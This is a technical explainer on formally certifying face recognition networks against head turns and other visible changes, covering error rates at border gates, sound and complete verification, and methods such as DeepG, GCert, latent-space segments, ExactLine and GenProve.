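# Certifying face recognition against changes of pose, expression and other visible attributes

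## What does it mean to certify a face recognition model?

Face recognition is the automated comparison of photographs of faces. Border agencies use it to check that a traveller matches a passport, and police forces use it to look for a suspect in a collection of photographs. Neural networks make the comparison, and their answer can change when the same person turns their head, closes their eyes or puts on glasses. Developers usually measure this weakness by counting errors on many test photographs. Certifying a model instead means proving that its output keeps a stated property over a whole set of inputs, for example that a border gate recognises a given traveller at every head angle from 0 to 30 degrees. Computer scientists often call this "verification", a word that biometrics specialists use for the comparison of two faces.

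### From two photographs to a decision

A traveller steps up to an automated border gate. The passport's chip holds a photograph of a face from the front. The gate's camera takes a new photograph while the traveller is glancing at a suitcase, with their head turned 25 degrees. The gate must check whether the two photographs show the same person.

The software first turns each photograph into an embedding, a vector of numbers that captures the distinguishing features of the face. Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026), in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, describe where this vector comes from. Engineers train a network to name the people in a large set of labelled photographs, then take the output of its last layer but one as the embedding. If the training works, photographs of one person end up close together. The software then computes the similarity of the two embeddings, typically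 as the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

Here x and x′ are the photographs and g is the network. The score reaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The gate opens if the score exceeds the decision threshold t.

This one-to-one comparison is face verification. Face identification is a one-to-many search, in which the software compares a new photograph with every enrolled person and returns the best candidates above the threshold. Some US departure gates use this search to let passengers board without showing paper. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of teaching slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson from the US standards institute NIST, warns against reading the scores as probabilities. Developers choose their own scales, and the owner of the system sets the threshold as a matter of policy.

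That policy trades one kind of error against another. Two photographs of the same person form a genuine pair, and photographs of two different people form an impostor pair. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects:

FMR(t) = P(s > t | different people)

FNMR(t) = P(s ≤ t | same person)

Raising the match threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate travellers, so a false non-match rate means little without the corresponding false match rate. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), which governs the EU's register of short-stay visitors, requires a false non-match rate below 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%. NIST tests at a much stricter false match rate of one in a million. According to Grother and colleagues, one US developer's algorithms rejected 28%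 of genuine pairs at that setting in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023.

A turned head matters mainly for the false non-match rate, because it can push the score of a genuine pair below the threshold. The European rules avoid much of the problem by requiring frontal photographs. Gates may become less strict about posture, though. Kimery (2026) reports in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* that the US border agency wants to capture faces in motion, so that travellers no longer have to stop and align themselves. NIST already has a separate test category for visa photographs with the head turned by 45 degrees or more. One new algorithm came fourth on police mugshots and fourteenth in that category, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

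Good algorithms can recognize faces even when the head is turned far from the camera. Grother and colleagues show photographs of one man with his head turned by 50, 60 and even 90 degrees, and a search with each photograph found him among 12 million others. But these are single photographs, and success at 50 and 60 degrees does not prove success at 55.

### Testing, attacking and certifying

The usual argument for certification is that tests leave gaps between the inputs they check. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test checks one input, while the set of admissible inputs may be infinite. Tests also lack enough data when errors are rare. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, gives the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection with 3,000 impostor pairs. At a false match rate of 0.01%,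 fewer than one of those pairs should pass, so the collection cannot measure such a rate reliably. Even a well-measured rate is an average over many people, so it does not show how the gate will treat a particular traveller at a particular angle.

An attack is a deliberate search for an input that makes the model fail. Attackers have found many such inputs, including images with changes too small for a person to see. A successful attack proves that the model can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was too weak. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recall many defences that withstood known attacks and then failed against better ones. Attacks therefore tend to overestimate how stable a model is. Proofs underestimate it, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, because they may fail to cover inputs that are safe, so the true figure lies between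 the two estimates.

The property to prove has a simple form. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, write it as:

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in { τ(x, δ) : 0 ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖δ_max‖ }

In this formula, x is the original image, τ is the transformation and δ is its extent, such as an angle. The model's answer f must stay the same for every image the transformation can produce at extents up to δ_max. In face identification, f(x) is the name of the enrolled person. At the border gate, f(x) is "open" or "stay shut", with the passport photograph held fixed.

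The formula compares the model only with itself. If the gate wrongly admits an impostor who faces the camera, a valid certificate may prove that it also admits the impostor at every angle up to 30 degrees. Brau and colleagues note that certificates in general establish a stable answer, not necessarily a correct one. They add that a model can be very stable even when there is no practical way to prove it.

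### How strong the guarantee is

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a property that fails somewhere in the set. It is complete if it certifies every property that holds throughout the set. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound method as one that misses no violation but may raise false alarms, and a complete method as one that raises no false alarms.

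Interval arithmetic, one of the sound methods that need the least computation, shows how false alarms arise. It replaces each number in the network with a range and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the result. Suppose a network has one input x, a head turn scaled to run from 0 to 1. One neuron computes a = 2x, another computes b = x, and the gate opens if a − b + 0.6 is positive. Since a − b equals x, the result always lies between 0.6 and 1.6, so the gate always opens. But interval arithmetic records only that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, not that they rise together. It must therefore allow for a = 0 with b = 1, and its range for the result runs from −0.4 to 2.6. Because this range includes negative values, the method fails to certify that the gate always opens, even though it does.

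This can be fixed by splitting the head turn in the middle and treating each half separately. The lower bounds then become 0.1 and 0.6, and the proof succeeds. A real network, however, can require a huge number of pieces. Complete certification of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep growth of computing time in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Most tools for larger networks are therefore sound but not complete. When such a tool returns "not certified", the user cannot tell whether the model fails somewhere or the bounds were too loose.

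A guarantee can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate holds without exception. A probabilistic one comes from a procedure that uses random samples and has a small, known chance, such as 0.1%, of certifying something false. The best-known example, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. It uses the vote to derive a certified radius, the size of change within which this averaged model's answer cannot flip. Yuan and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees less desirable where security is critical. But in the comparison by Li and colleagues, smoothing methods handled ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, while the deterministic methods handled only smaller images. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a false certificate may also matter less at a gate than the choice of which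 changes to certify.

### Which changes

Yuan and colleagues classify image changes by how hard they are to express mathematically. The face examples below follow their scheme.

| Class | What happens to the image | Example at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level | Pixel values rise, fall or pick up noise | A lamp brightens the whole picture |
| Geometric | Pixels move to new positions by a formula | A crooked camera tilts the picture |
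| Stylised | A filter or a new visual style covers the image | The traveller's walking pace blurs the face |
| Perceptual-level | The image shows something different | The traveller turns the head or closes the eyes |

Most research on certification concerns pixel-level changes, because their mathematics is the easiest. Brightening an image, for instance, adds the same number to every pixel. Geometric transformations also have exact formulas. A rotation by an angle δ moves the pixel at position (i, j), measured from the centre, to (i cos δ − j sin δ, i sin δ + j cos δ). The pixel value at a fixed position changes with δ in a complicated way, which makes proofs harder, but the angle and the original image determine the result.

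Such a rotation changes the picture in much the same way as roll, in which the traveller tilts the head towards one shoulder. It does not reproduce yaw (looking to the side) or pitch (nodding), which hide some parts of the head and reveal others, such as an ear or part of a cheek. The original photograph does not show the newly visible parts, and no formula can compute their pixels from it without information about the shape and surface of the head.

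Even for flat pictures, the share of cases that can be certified depends heavily on the axis of rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of perspective, such as those seen when a poster turns away from the viewer. On images of handwritten digits, its method certified 61% of cases against a roll of up to 5 degrees, 25% against an equal yaw and 5% against an equal pitch. On small colour photographs of objects and animals, it certified 69%, 7% and 10%. These results don't apply directly to faces, which are not flat, but they are a reason to distrust a certificate for "rotation" that does not name the axis.

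### Three answers a certificate can give

Suppose a traveller at the passport gate turns their head from 0 to 40 degrees. The gate accepts them up to 24 degrees, rejects them between 24 and 28, accepts them again between 28 and 36, and rejects them beyond that. The numbers are invented, but this pattern is possible because the similarity a neural network computes doesn't have to fall steadily as the head turns.

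A yes-or-no certificate fails for the range up to 40 degrees, and would fail even if the gate went wrong over only one of those degrees. For the range up to 20 degrees, the answer is yes. Two numbers measure the model's tolerance. The largest safe extent is 24 degrees, and the safe fraction is 80%, because the gate accepts the traveller over 32 of the 40 degrees. Quantitative certification bounds the safe fraction from both sides, with a result such as "between 78% and 83%".

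Safe extent and safe fraction can rank models differently. A second gate that accepts every angle up to 30 degrees and none beyond has a larger safe extent than the first gate but a smaller safe fraction, 75%. The second gate is clearly better for travellers who rarely turn their heads more than 30 degrees. The safe fraction counts every angle equally and does not show where the failures are, so it is most useful for measuring how much of the range fails when a model does not pass a yes-or-no certificate.

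Researchers have computed such fractions in several ways. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) runs tests until it has enough for a statistical guarantee. This works on large networks but leaves a small chance of error. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, compute bounds that hold with certainty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also obtain a guaranteed range, for inputs that follow a given probability distribution. Such a distribution could in principle give common head angles more weight than rare ones. Mirman and colleagues call a statement about a fraction "probabilistic" even when its bounds are certain, and Yuan and colleagues renamed it "quantitative" for that reason.

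### Generators and piecewise-linear networks

All three answers require a precise description of the images that a head turn can produce. No formula gives these images, so researchers use a generator, a neural network that turns a vector into an image. The vectors are much shorter than the list of pixels, and the space they form is called the latent space. Once the generator has been trained on many photographs of faces, a small move in this space can change what the image shows, such as the direction of the gaze or the length of the hair.

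Mirman and colleagues use this to describe a turning head. They take a photograph and its mirror image, and a second network, the encoder, finds a latent vector for each, e₁ and e₂. A latent segment is the straight line between these vectors, made up of the points e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) with α between 0 and 1. As α grows, the generator produces the head at intermediate angles, whereas averaging the two photographs pixel by pixel would give a double exposure. GCert, the framework of Yuan and colleagues, also works with latent segments but finds their directions differently.

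A segment is convenient because many neural networks are piecewise linear. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies the ReLU function, max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the network acts as a linear map plus a constant, so straight lines stay straight, and they bend where a neuron switches.

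With two neurons, for example, ReLU bends the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 2) at its midpoint, (0, 1). The first coordinate is negative on the first half, so ReLU sets it to zero, and that half now runs straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The second half still runs diagonally from (0, 1) to (1, 2), so the output is a chain of two segments. Further layers may add more bends, but the chain still describes the output exactly.

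If the generator and the recognition model are both ReLU networks, they can be joined into a single network that maps latent vectors to scores. This network maps a head turn, represented as a line segment in latent space, to a chain of line segments in score space. If the model picks the enrolled person with the highest score, the remaining check is simple, because the difference between two scores changes sign at most once on each segment. Face verification is harder to handle because cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the embeddings, which is not a piecewise linear operation.

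## How can a turned head be written as a set of inputs that a proof can cover?

A certificate for a turning head has to cover every image the turn can produce. When a flat photograph rotates in its own plane, most methods enclose the rotated images in a larger, simpler set. These methods rely on a formula for every pixel. A turning head has no such formula, so most researchers use a generator instead.

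### Rotating a flat picture

In matrix form, the formula for rotating a picture by an angle φ is

R(φ) = [cos φ, −sin φ ; sin φ, cos φ],

with a semicolon between the two rows. Image software applies it backwards. For each position in the new picture, it finds the point of the original that lands there. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. The common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearest ones the most weight.

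*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of rotating a handwritten digit by −45 degrees, with pixels at odd coordinates. To find the new value of the pixel at (5, 1), the software rotates this position back to (2√2, 3√2), or about (2.83, 4.24). It then averages the four surrounding pixels, with weights of about 57% for (3, 5), 35% for (3, 3), 5% for (1, 5) and 3% for (1, 3). The result is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

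Each of these weights is the product of a horizontal and a vertical factor, both of which depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. The formula changes when the point crosses into the next square of four pixels. For rotations in the other direction, the same pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians (6 to 40 degrees). The value falls by 0.01 between the first two angles and by 0.35 between the last two, so a straight line cannot describe how it changes with the angle.

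### How DeepG encloses the rotated images

DeepG, the system that Balunović and colleagues built, places one straight line below each pixel's curve and another above it. It computes the lower line in three steps.

1. It samples some angles and finds the line that stays below all the sampled values while lying as close to them as possible on average. For the five values above, this line is 1.07 − 0.9φ. It touches the first and last samples, but it may rise above the curve somewhere between samples.
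2. It bounds how far the line can rise above the curve. To do this, it computes a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. Within an interval, the gap can differ from its value at the midpoint by at most this constant times half the interval's width. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound until the bound is tight enough. In the example, the line is too high by at most 0.10.
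3. It lowers the line by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, lies below the curve at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

The bands around all the pixels define a set of images. This set contains every rotated version of the digit, along with many images that are not rotations, such as one where a pixel's value is on its lower line and its neighbour's is on its upper line. If the network answers correctly on the whole set, it answers correctly on every rotation. If the proof fails, the cause may be one of the extra images rather than a rotation.

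Sloping lines allow far fewer extra images than a constant range for each pixel. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images, compared with 7.1% for constant ranges. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77% and zero. DeepG also worked on a network with 312,000 neurons, where it certified 91.1% of small colour photographs, though only for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Each image took almost nine minutes on average, nearly all of it spent checking the network, since computing the lines took only about 25 seconds.

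*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight line with several linear pieces, which follow the curve more closely. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) that the solver behind that method has trouble with large networks. Their method, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's straight lines but replaces the repeated splitting with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, which makes it up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision. They want to use it to certify runway detection for landing aircraft.

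### Why the same method fails for a turning head

DeepG requires the value of each pixel at every angle. For a turning head, one might have only photographs of the two ends of the turn. An obvious choice of input set is the smallest simple set that contains both photographs.

Most fast certification methods use convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their members. Constant ranges and the bands of DeepG are both convex. The straight line between two photographs passes through their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double exposure with two noses. Mirman and colleagues point out that every convex set containing both photographs also contains this average, so the proof must cover it too.

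A gate can accept every image in a head turn even though no proof based on a single convex set can show it. Suppose an image has two pixels, with (1, 0) for a head turned left, (0, 1) for a head turned right and (1, 1) for a head facing the camera, which fills both pixels. During the turn, the image moves from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 1), and at least one pixel is always at 1, so a gate that opens whenever some pixel exceeds 0.8 accepts the whole turn. But every convex set that contains both ends of the turn also contains their average, (0.5, 0.5), which the gate rejects, so the proof fails.

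Flat rotation has the same problem, since averaging a digit tilted left with the same digit tilted right also gives a meaningless image. DeepG avoids this by splitting the range of angles into small intervals. Two pictures a degree apart are so alike that their average is close to a real rotation. Splitting a head turn in the same way requires images of the head at each dividing angle, which are not available.

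### A photograph and its mirror image

Mirman and colleagues connect a photograph to its mirror image with a line segment in the generator's latent space. The generator maps this segment to a curve of images, which can avoid the double exposure that comes from averaging the two photographs. The certification method must follow the curve closely, because a single convex set around it would contain that average. Mirman and colleagues tried two convex methods on 100 pairs of handwritten digits, and neither proved anything.

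Mirroring is an easy way to get a second view, but it limits which turns the segment can contain. If the original shows a head turned 20 degrees to the left, the segment should run from that pose to 20 degrees to the right. A front-facing passport photograph is almost its own mirror image, so its segment contains hardly any turn. Mirroring also moves a mole or a hair parting to the other side of the head, so the far end of the segment doesn't show exactly the same person.

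A more general weakness is that nothing restricts a segment between two encodings to changes of pose, so other attributes may change too. Yuan and colleagues warn that gender may change between two faces with different orientations. They add that the images in between may not be intermediate, so a segment between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may contain one rotated by 90 degrees.

Mirman and colleagues tested for such changes with a network that detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". None of the 40 concerns pose, so a perfect turn should change none of them. The team proved that at least 32 stayed the same along the whole segment. The proof only shows whether the two networks agree, so for the other attributes it doesn't show whether the detector made a mistake or the generator changed the face.

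### Finding a direction that changes one thing

GCert, the framework of Yuan and colleagues, does without the second photograph. It looks for a direction in latent space that changes one property of the face, and it moves the photograph's latent vector along that direction:

x′ = G(z + ‖δ‖ · s)

Here z is the latent vector of the photograph x, and G is the generator. The unit vector s gives the direction of the change, and ‖δ‖ is the extent of the change. The images for all extents from zero to the maximum come from a single line segment in latent space.

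The search for s starts with the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per pixel value and one column per latent number. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that latent number grows. A small step Δz changes the image by about J·Δz, and the squared size of this change is Δzᵀ(JᵀJ)Δz. The matrix JᵀJ therefore determines how strongly a small step in each direction changes the image.

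Suppose a generator has only three latent numbers, and at the current face

JᵀJ = [5, 4, 0 ; 4, 5, 0 ; 0, 0, 0].

A step of length 0.1 that increases the first two numbers by the same amount changes the image by 0.3. A step of the same length that increases the first and decreases the second changes it by 0.1. Changing the third number has no effect. Singular value decomposition is a standard way to find such directions, all at right angles to one another, and rank them by how much a step along each changes the image.

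A real generator is likely to have many weak directions, because directions get lost from layer to layer, but their strength is rarely exactly zero. The number of independent directions that affect the output is the rank of the Jacobian, and *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives a lemma that this rank can never rise as layers are added. GCert therefore splits JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix and a remainder, which it treats as noise, and applies the decomposition to the low-rank matrix. If that matrix has rank r, GCert treats the first r directions as changing the image and the rest as having no effect.

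Yuan and colleagues found a rank of about 35 for CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but only two to four directions for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They attributed the difference to image resolution, but the collections also differ in subject, and they used a different type of generator for each.

The figure of 35 also depends on how strictly the method separates signal from noise, so it is not a count of the ways a face can change. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) examined the same kind of low-rank split and found that the rank kept falling as the setting became stricter. It levelled off only after the discarded part had grown to more than half the size of the original matrix.

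What each direction changes, such as the turn of the head or the hair, cannot be worked out from the algebra, so someone has to look at the images and decide. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is also not measured in degrees, so a border agency cannot tell from a certificate up to ‖δ‖ = 2 how far a traveller may turn. Yuan and colleagues concede that they cannot automatically determine whether a given perceptual change is present, or how large it is.

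The generator's training images limit which changes the directions can produce. In a controlled experiment with drawings of rectangles, the generator could produce only the kinds of change in its training images, and only up to the largest extent found there, though it did fill in missing intermediate extents. By the same logic, a generator trained on portraits that nearly all face the camera would not support a certificate for a profile view.

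### Keeping the change local and gradual

A direction that closes the eyes may also change something else. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) shows that some of the directions that altered the mouth most also changed the colour of the face.

GCert corrects for this with a projection. It computes one Jacobian for the pixels of the eyes and another for the rest of the picture, the background. From the second, it takes the directions that leave the background alone and writes them as the columns of a matrix B. It then replaces the eye direction v with

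s = B Bᵀ v,

which keeps only the part of v that does not affect the background. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes the eyes, and only the first latent number affects the background. The projection removes the first number and leaves (0, 0.8, 0). *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) also computes Jacobians for single regions of the picture, and found directions that close the eyes or turn the gaze aside.

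The projection does not help with a turning head, because a turn changes nearly the whole picture. GCert therefore treats the whole picture as the region to change, which leaves no background to protect. Only the right angles between the directions separate the turn from other changes, such as a change in apparent gender.

The images must also change gradually along the segment, since a sudden jump could bring in a face that does not belong to the turn. To prevent jumps, GCert trains the generator with an extra penalty. In each training round, it picks two random latent vectors z₀ and z₁ and a point zₜ at the fraction t of the way between them. The penalty is

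‖ G(zₜ) − [ t · G(z₁) + (1 − t) · G(z₀) ] ‖.

Yuan and colleagues print a minus sign in place of the plus, but only the plus fits their description of what the penalty does. For example, the penalty pulls the image generated 30% of the way along the segment towards a blend of 70% of the first image and 30% of the second. When the two vectors are far apart, this blend is the double exposure that the latent segment is supposed to avoid. The generator's usual training objective favours realistic images, so the resulting face is a compromise between realism and the blend.

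For flat changes, Yuan and colleagues checked the result by generating pairs of images that differed by a known rotation, shift, scaling or shear, and sampling points on the segments between them. In all 10,000 checks, the intermediate image was within the expected range. For changes to faces, where the correct intermediate image is unknown, they showed example sequences instead.

The generator's final layer must also keep its output within the range of valid pixels. GCert does this with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) rather than the smooth S-shaped function that designers often use, which would turn straight segments into curves. GCert's function equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that. With this layer, the whole generator is piecewise linear. Yuan and colleagues built such generators for handwritten digits and for face photographs of 64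 by 64 pixels. The 35 directions come from portraits of 256 by 256 pixels, which they say are too large for certification tools.

### Does GCert give tighter bounds than DeepG?

Flat rotation is one of the few changes that both DeepG and GCert can represent. Yuan and colleagues compared the two on 100 handwritten digits. For each pixel, they measured the distance between the lower and upper bounds on its value, and averaged these distances.

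| Change | DeepG | GCert |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 30 degrees either way | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| Shift by up to 4 pixels either way | 0.144 | 0.087 |

GCert's bounds are 38% and 40% narrower than DeepG's, which fits the "around 40%" in the paper's results section. The introduction gives around 60%, probably because it uses GCert as the baseline, against which DeepG's bounds are 60% and 66% wider. GCert took about 0.2 seconds per image and DeepG over 2 seconds, but they ran on different hardware, and Yuan and colleagues do not claim the speed as an advantage of their method.

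GCert's narrower bounds are better than DeepG's only if they enclose the same images. DeepG provably encloses every rotation of the actual digit, whereas GCert encloses generated approximations of those rotations, and the comparison did not include a test of whether the true rotations lie inside GCert's bounds. Yuan and colleagues checked the generated pictures by the size, position and angle of a rectangle drawn around each digit. They did not compare them with real rotations pixel by pixel, because different interpolation methods give different pixel values for the same rotation. DeepG is thus the safer choice wherever a formula for the change exists, but GCert can also handle closing eyes and turning heads, which have no such formula.

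### Starting inside the network

Both the mirror-image method and GCert place a generator in front of the model they certify. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) raise two objections to this in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*. The proof has to pass through the generator as well as the model, which takes a lot of computation. It also covers only what the generator can draw. If a generator cannot draw glasses, for instance, a proof may wrongly suggest that glasses make no difference to the model.

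Hanspal and Lomuscio instead split the model in two. The early layers turn a photograph into a list of features, and the later layers turn the features into an answer. At the split, they attach an encoding head, a small network that converts the features into a latent vector of the same length. The head is invertible, so every latent vector corresponds to exactly one list of features. In the simplest case, the head multiplies the features by a matrix W and then applies an invertible function. To recover the features, it undoes the function and multiplies by W⁻¹.

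One method certifies a change of pose using two real photographs. It runs each through the recognition network's early layers and then an invertible network head, which maps the resulting features to a latent vector. It draws a line segment between the two latent vectors, and the inverse of the network head maps this segment to a set of features. A standard verification tool then checks the later layers on that set. A generator is still needed to train the latent space and to display failures as pictures, but the proof does not involve it.

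Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this on celebrity photographs and their mirror images. The model was a small classifier that labels a face as male or female, so the results are about gender labels, not identity. They ran 100 queries for each set-up, first with generators of different sizes in front of the classifier and then with encoding heads at different depths.

| Set-up | Activations in the proof | Proved stable | Failure found | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
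|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Medium generator | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| Large generator | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Head, latest cut | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Head, second-latest cut | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Head, third-latest cut | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Head, earliest cut | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

With the large generator, the tool spent about 13 minutes on each undecided query. The encoding heads took less than two seconds per proof, even with a bigger classifier and photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, and still gave 95 or 96 proofs out of 100. The method also gave 94 proofs out of 100 for changes of viewpoint on computer-drawn objects such as chairs, with a widely used network, ResNet18.

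Each set-up tests a different set of inputs, so the higher number of proofs does not mean that the classifier is more stable than the generator-based method suggested. Even among the encoding heads, the number varies between 88 and 99 with the position of the cut. A feature list on the segment may not belong to any possible photograph, and the feature list of a real photograph of the head at an intermediate angle may lie off the segment. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they have not solved this problem. For traffic signs, clothes and drawn objects, they could produce the intermediate poses and measure how far these lay from the segment, but they report no such measurement for faces.

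Only 34% of the failing latent vectors for faces produced pictures that the full classifier also got wrong, which suggests that the match is loose. But a short search starting from these vectors found a genuine failure in every case, so they were still useful as warnings.

### From latent regions to three-dimensional heads

More recent work relaxes the requirements that the generator be piecewise linear and that the input be a line segment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method for generators with smooth activation functions, such as S-shaped ones. It starts with rough bounds on these functions and refines them where the proof requires tighter ones. When a proof fails, the method returns the image that caused the failure, so a person can judge whether the model made a mistake or the generator produced a bad image.

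In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) certify whole regions of latent space. They group the latent vectors of road images by each image's steering action and enclose each group in a convex region with flat sides. Each region covers many images but does not separate the ways in which they differ, so it would suit a claim about faces in general better than a claim about one traveller turning their head.

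A three-dimensional model could make the generator unnecessary. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes made of many soft, coloured blobs in space, which software can learn from ordinary photographs. For a camera that moves or rotates within a given range, the program computes the lowest and highest colour each pixel can take. It handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. The published tests cover objects and scenes, such as a toy bulldozer, but not faces.

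For a head, this approach would let the certificate state its range in degrees, which latent segments do not, because a camera circling a motionless head records nearly the same images as a fixed camera in front of a turning one, apart from the lighting and the background. It would first require a three-dimensional model of each traveller, and one passport photograph is probably not enough to build one. The colour ranges also form a convex set, which would again contain the double exposure if the turn were wide. But a three-dimensional model supplies the image at every angle, so the turn can be divided into small steps, as DeepG does with a flat rotation.

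## How is the tolerated fraction of a change computed?

Together, the generator and the recognition model map a latent segment to a chain of straight pieces. The tolerated fraction is the share of the original segment that maps to the correct side of the decision boundary. To compute it, a program must find the points where the chain bends, or compute bounds guaranteed to contain any stretches of the chain that the program does not trace exactly.

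### Finding the bends

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find every bend with a method they call ExactLine. It goes through the network one layer at a time. Only the ReLU layers can bend the segment. Suppose a segment runs from Q to R just before a ReLU layer. At the fraction α of the way along, the i-th neuron has the value Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), which is zero at

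α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

If this number lies between 0 and 1, the neuron switches there and the segment may bend. ExactLine computes the number for every neuron in the layer, sorts the results and cuts the segment at those points.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that scores loan applications by age and income. An applicant earns $30,000 at age 20, and their income rises steadily to $50,000 at age 30. Just before the ReLU, the network's two neurons have the values (−1, 4) at age 20 and (2, −2) at age 30. The first neuron reaches zero at α = 1/3 and the second at α = 2/3, so the output bends when the applicant is about 23 and again when they are almost 27. The outputs at the two ends and the two bends determine the output at every age in between.

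The next ReLU layer may cut each of these pieces again. Because each piece is still straight when it reaches that layer, a cut halfway along it corresponds to a cut halfway along the matching part of the latent segment. The program can therefore trace every bend, at any depth in the network, back to a position on that segment.

An exact method can reveal failures that samples miss. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They varied the distance to an oncoming plane and found a range of distances where the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong left" and back. None of the sampled distances fell in this range.

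### Why a line costs less than a region

A value that changes at a constant rate along a segment can cross zero at most once. A layer of d neurons therefore cuts each piece into at most d + 1 new ones, and l such layers produce at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces. For a fixed number of layers, this limit grows polynomially with layer width.

With d neurons, a region with many dimensions can contain points for all 2ᵈ combinations of active and inactive neurons. In a network with three layers of 100 neurons, a line breaks into at most about a million pieces, while a method that checks every combination must check about 10³⁰ for a single layer. Yuan and colleagues use this difference in GCert, which analyzes line segments in latent space completely in polynomial rather than exponential time.

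The number of pieces can still, in theory, grow exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep network could produce far too many. In practice, most neurons never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted averages of roughly 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces for three networks along lines between a black picture and a small colour photograph. ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. It took over an hour on networks built for full-size photographs, and the values at the bends often filled hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change of input.

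Generators make the problem harder because they map a segment to a series of different pictures, which form a curve that bends a lot, whereas a classifier can map most of the segment to nearly the same scores. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generators' curves have more pieces, so the models that produce the most convincing head turns may take the most computation to analyse.

### Weights and boxes

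Mirman, Hägele and colleagues therefore gave up some exactness in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). Their method, GenProve, which they called ApproxLine in 2020, cuts segments as ExactLine does, but it also gives each piece a weight and merges some pieces into boxes.

The weight of a piece is its share of the original latent segment. When a ReLU layer cuts a piece, GenProve divides its weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts. Later layers may stretch or shrink a piece without changing its weight. A piece with a weight of 0.1 therefore covers a tenth of the latent segment, but not necessarily a tenth of the head turn in degrees, because the generator may turn the head faster in some places than in others. GenProve can also give some positions more weight than others, but Mirman and colleagues tested it only with equal weighting.

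The weights have to pass through every layer because a fraction, unlike a yes-or-no property, cannot simply be proved in two stages. A yes-or-no property can be proved by showing first that every generated picture lies in some set, and then that the recognition model answers correctly on that whole set. But if only 90% of the pictures lie in the set, the model may answer correctly on some, all or none of the other 10%.

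When a chain becomes too long, GenProve replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The box is assigned the combined weight of the pieces it replaces. It contains all of them, so the proof remains sound, but it also contains other points and does not record where inside it the weight lies. GenProve uses interval arithmetic to propagate the box through the remaining layers. A box never splits, so it does not increase the number of pieces.

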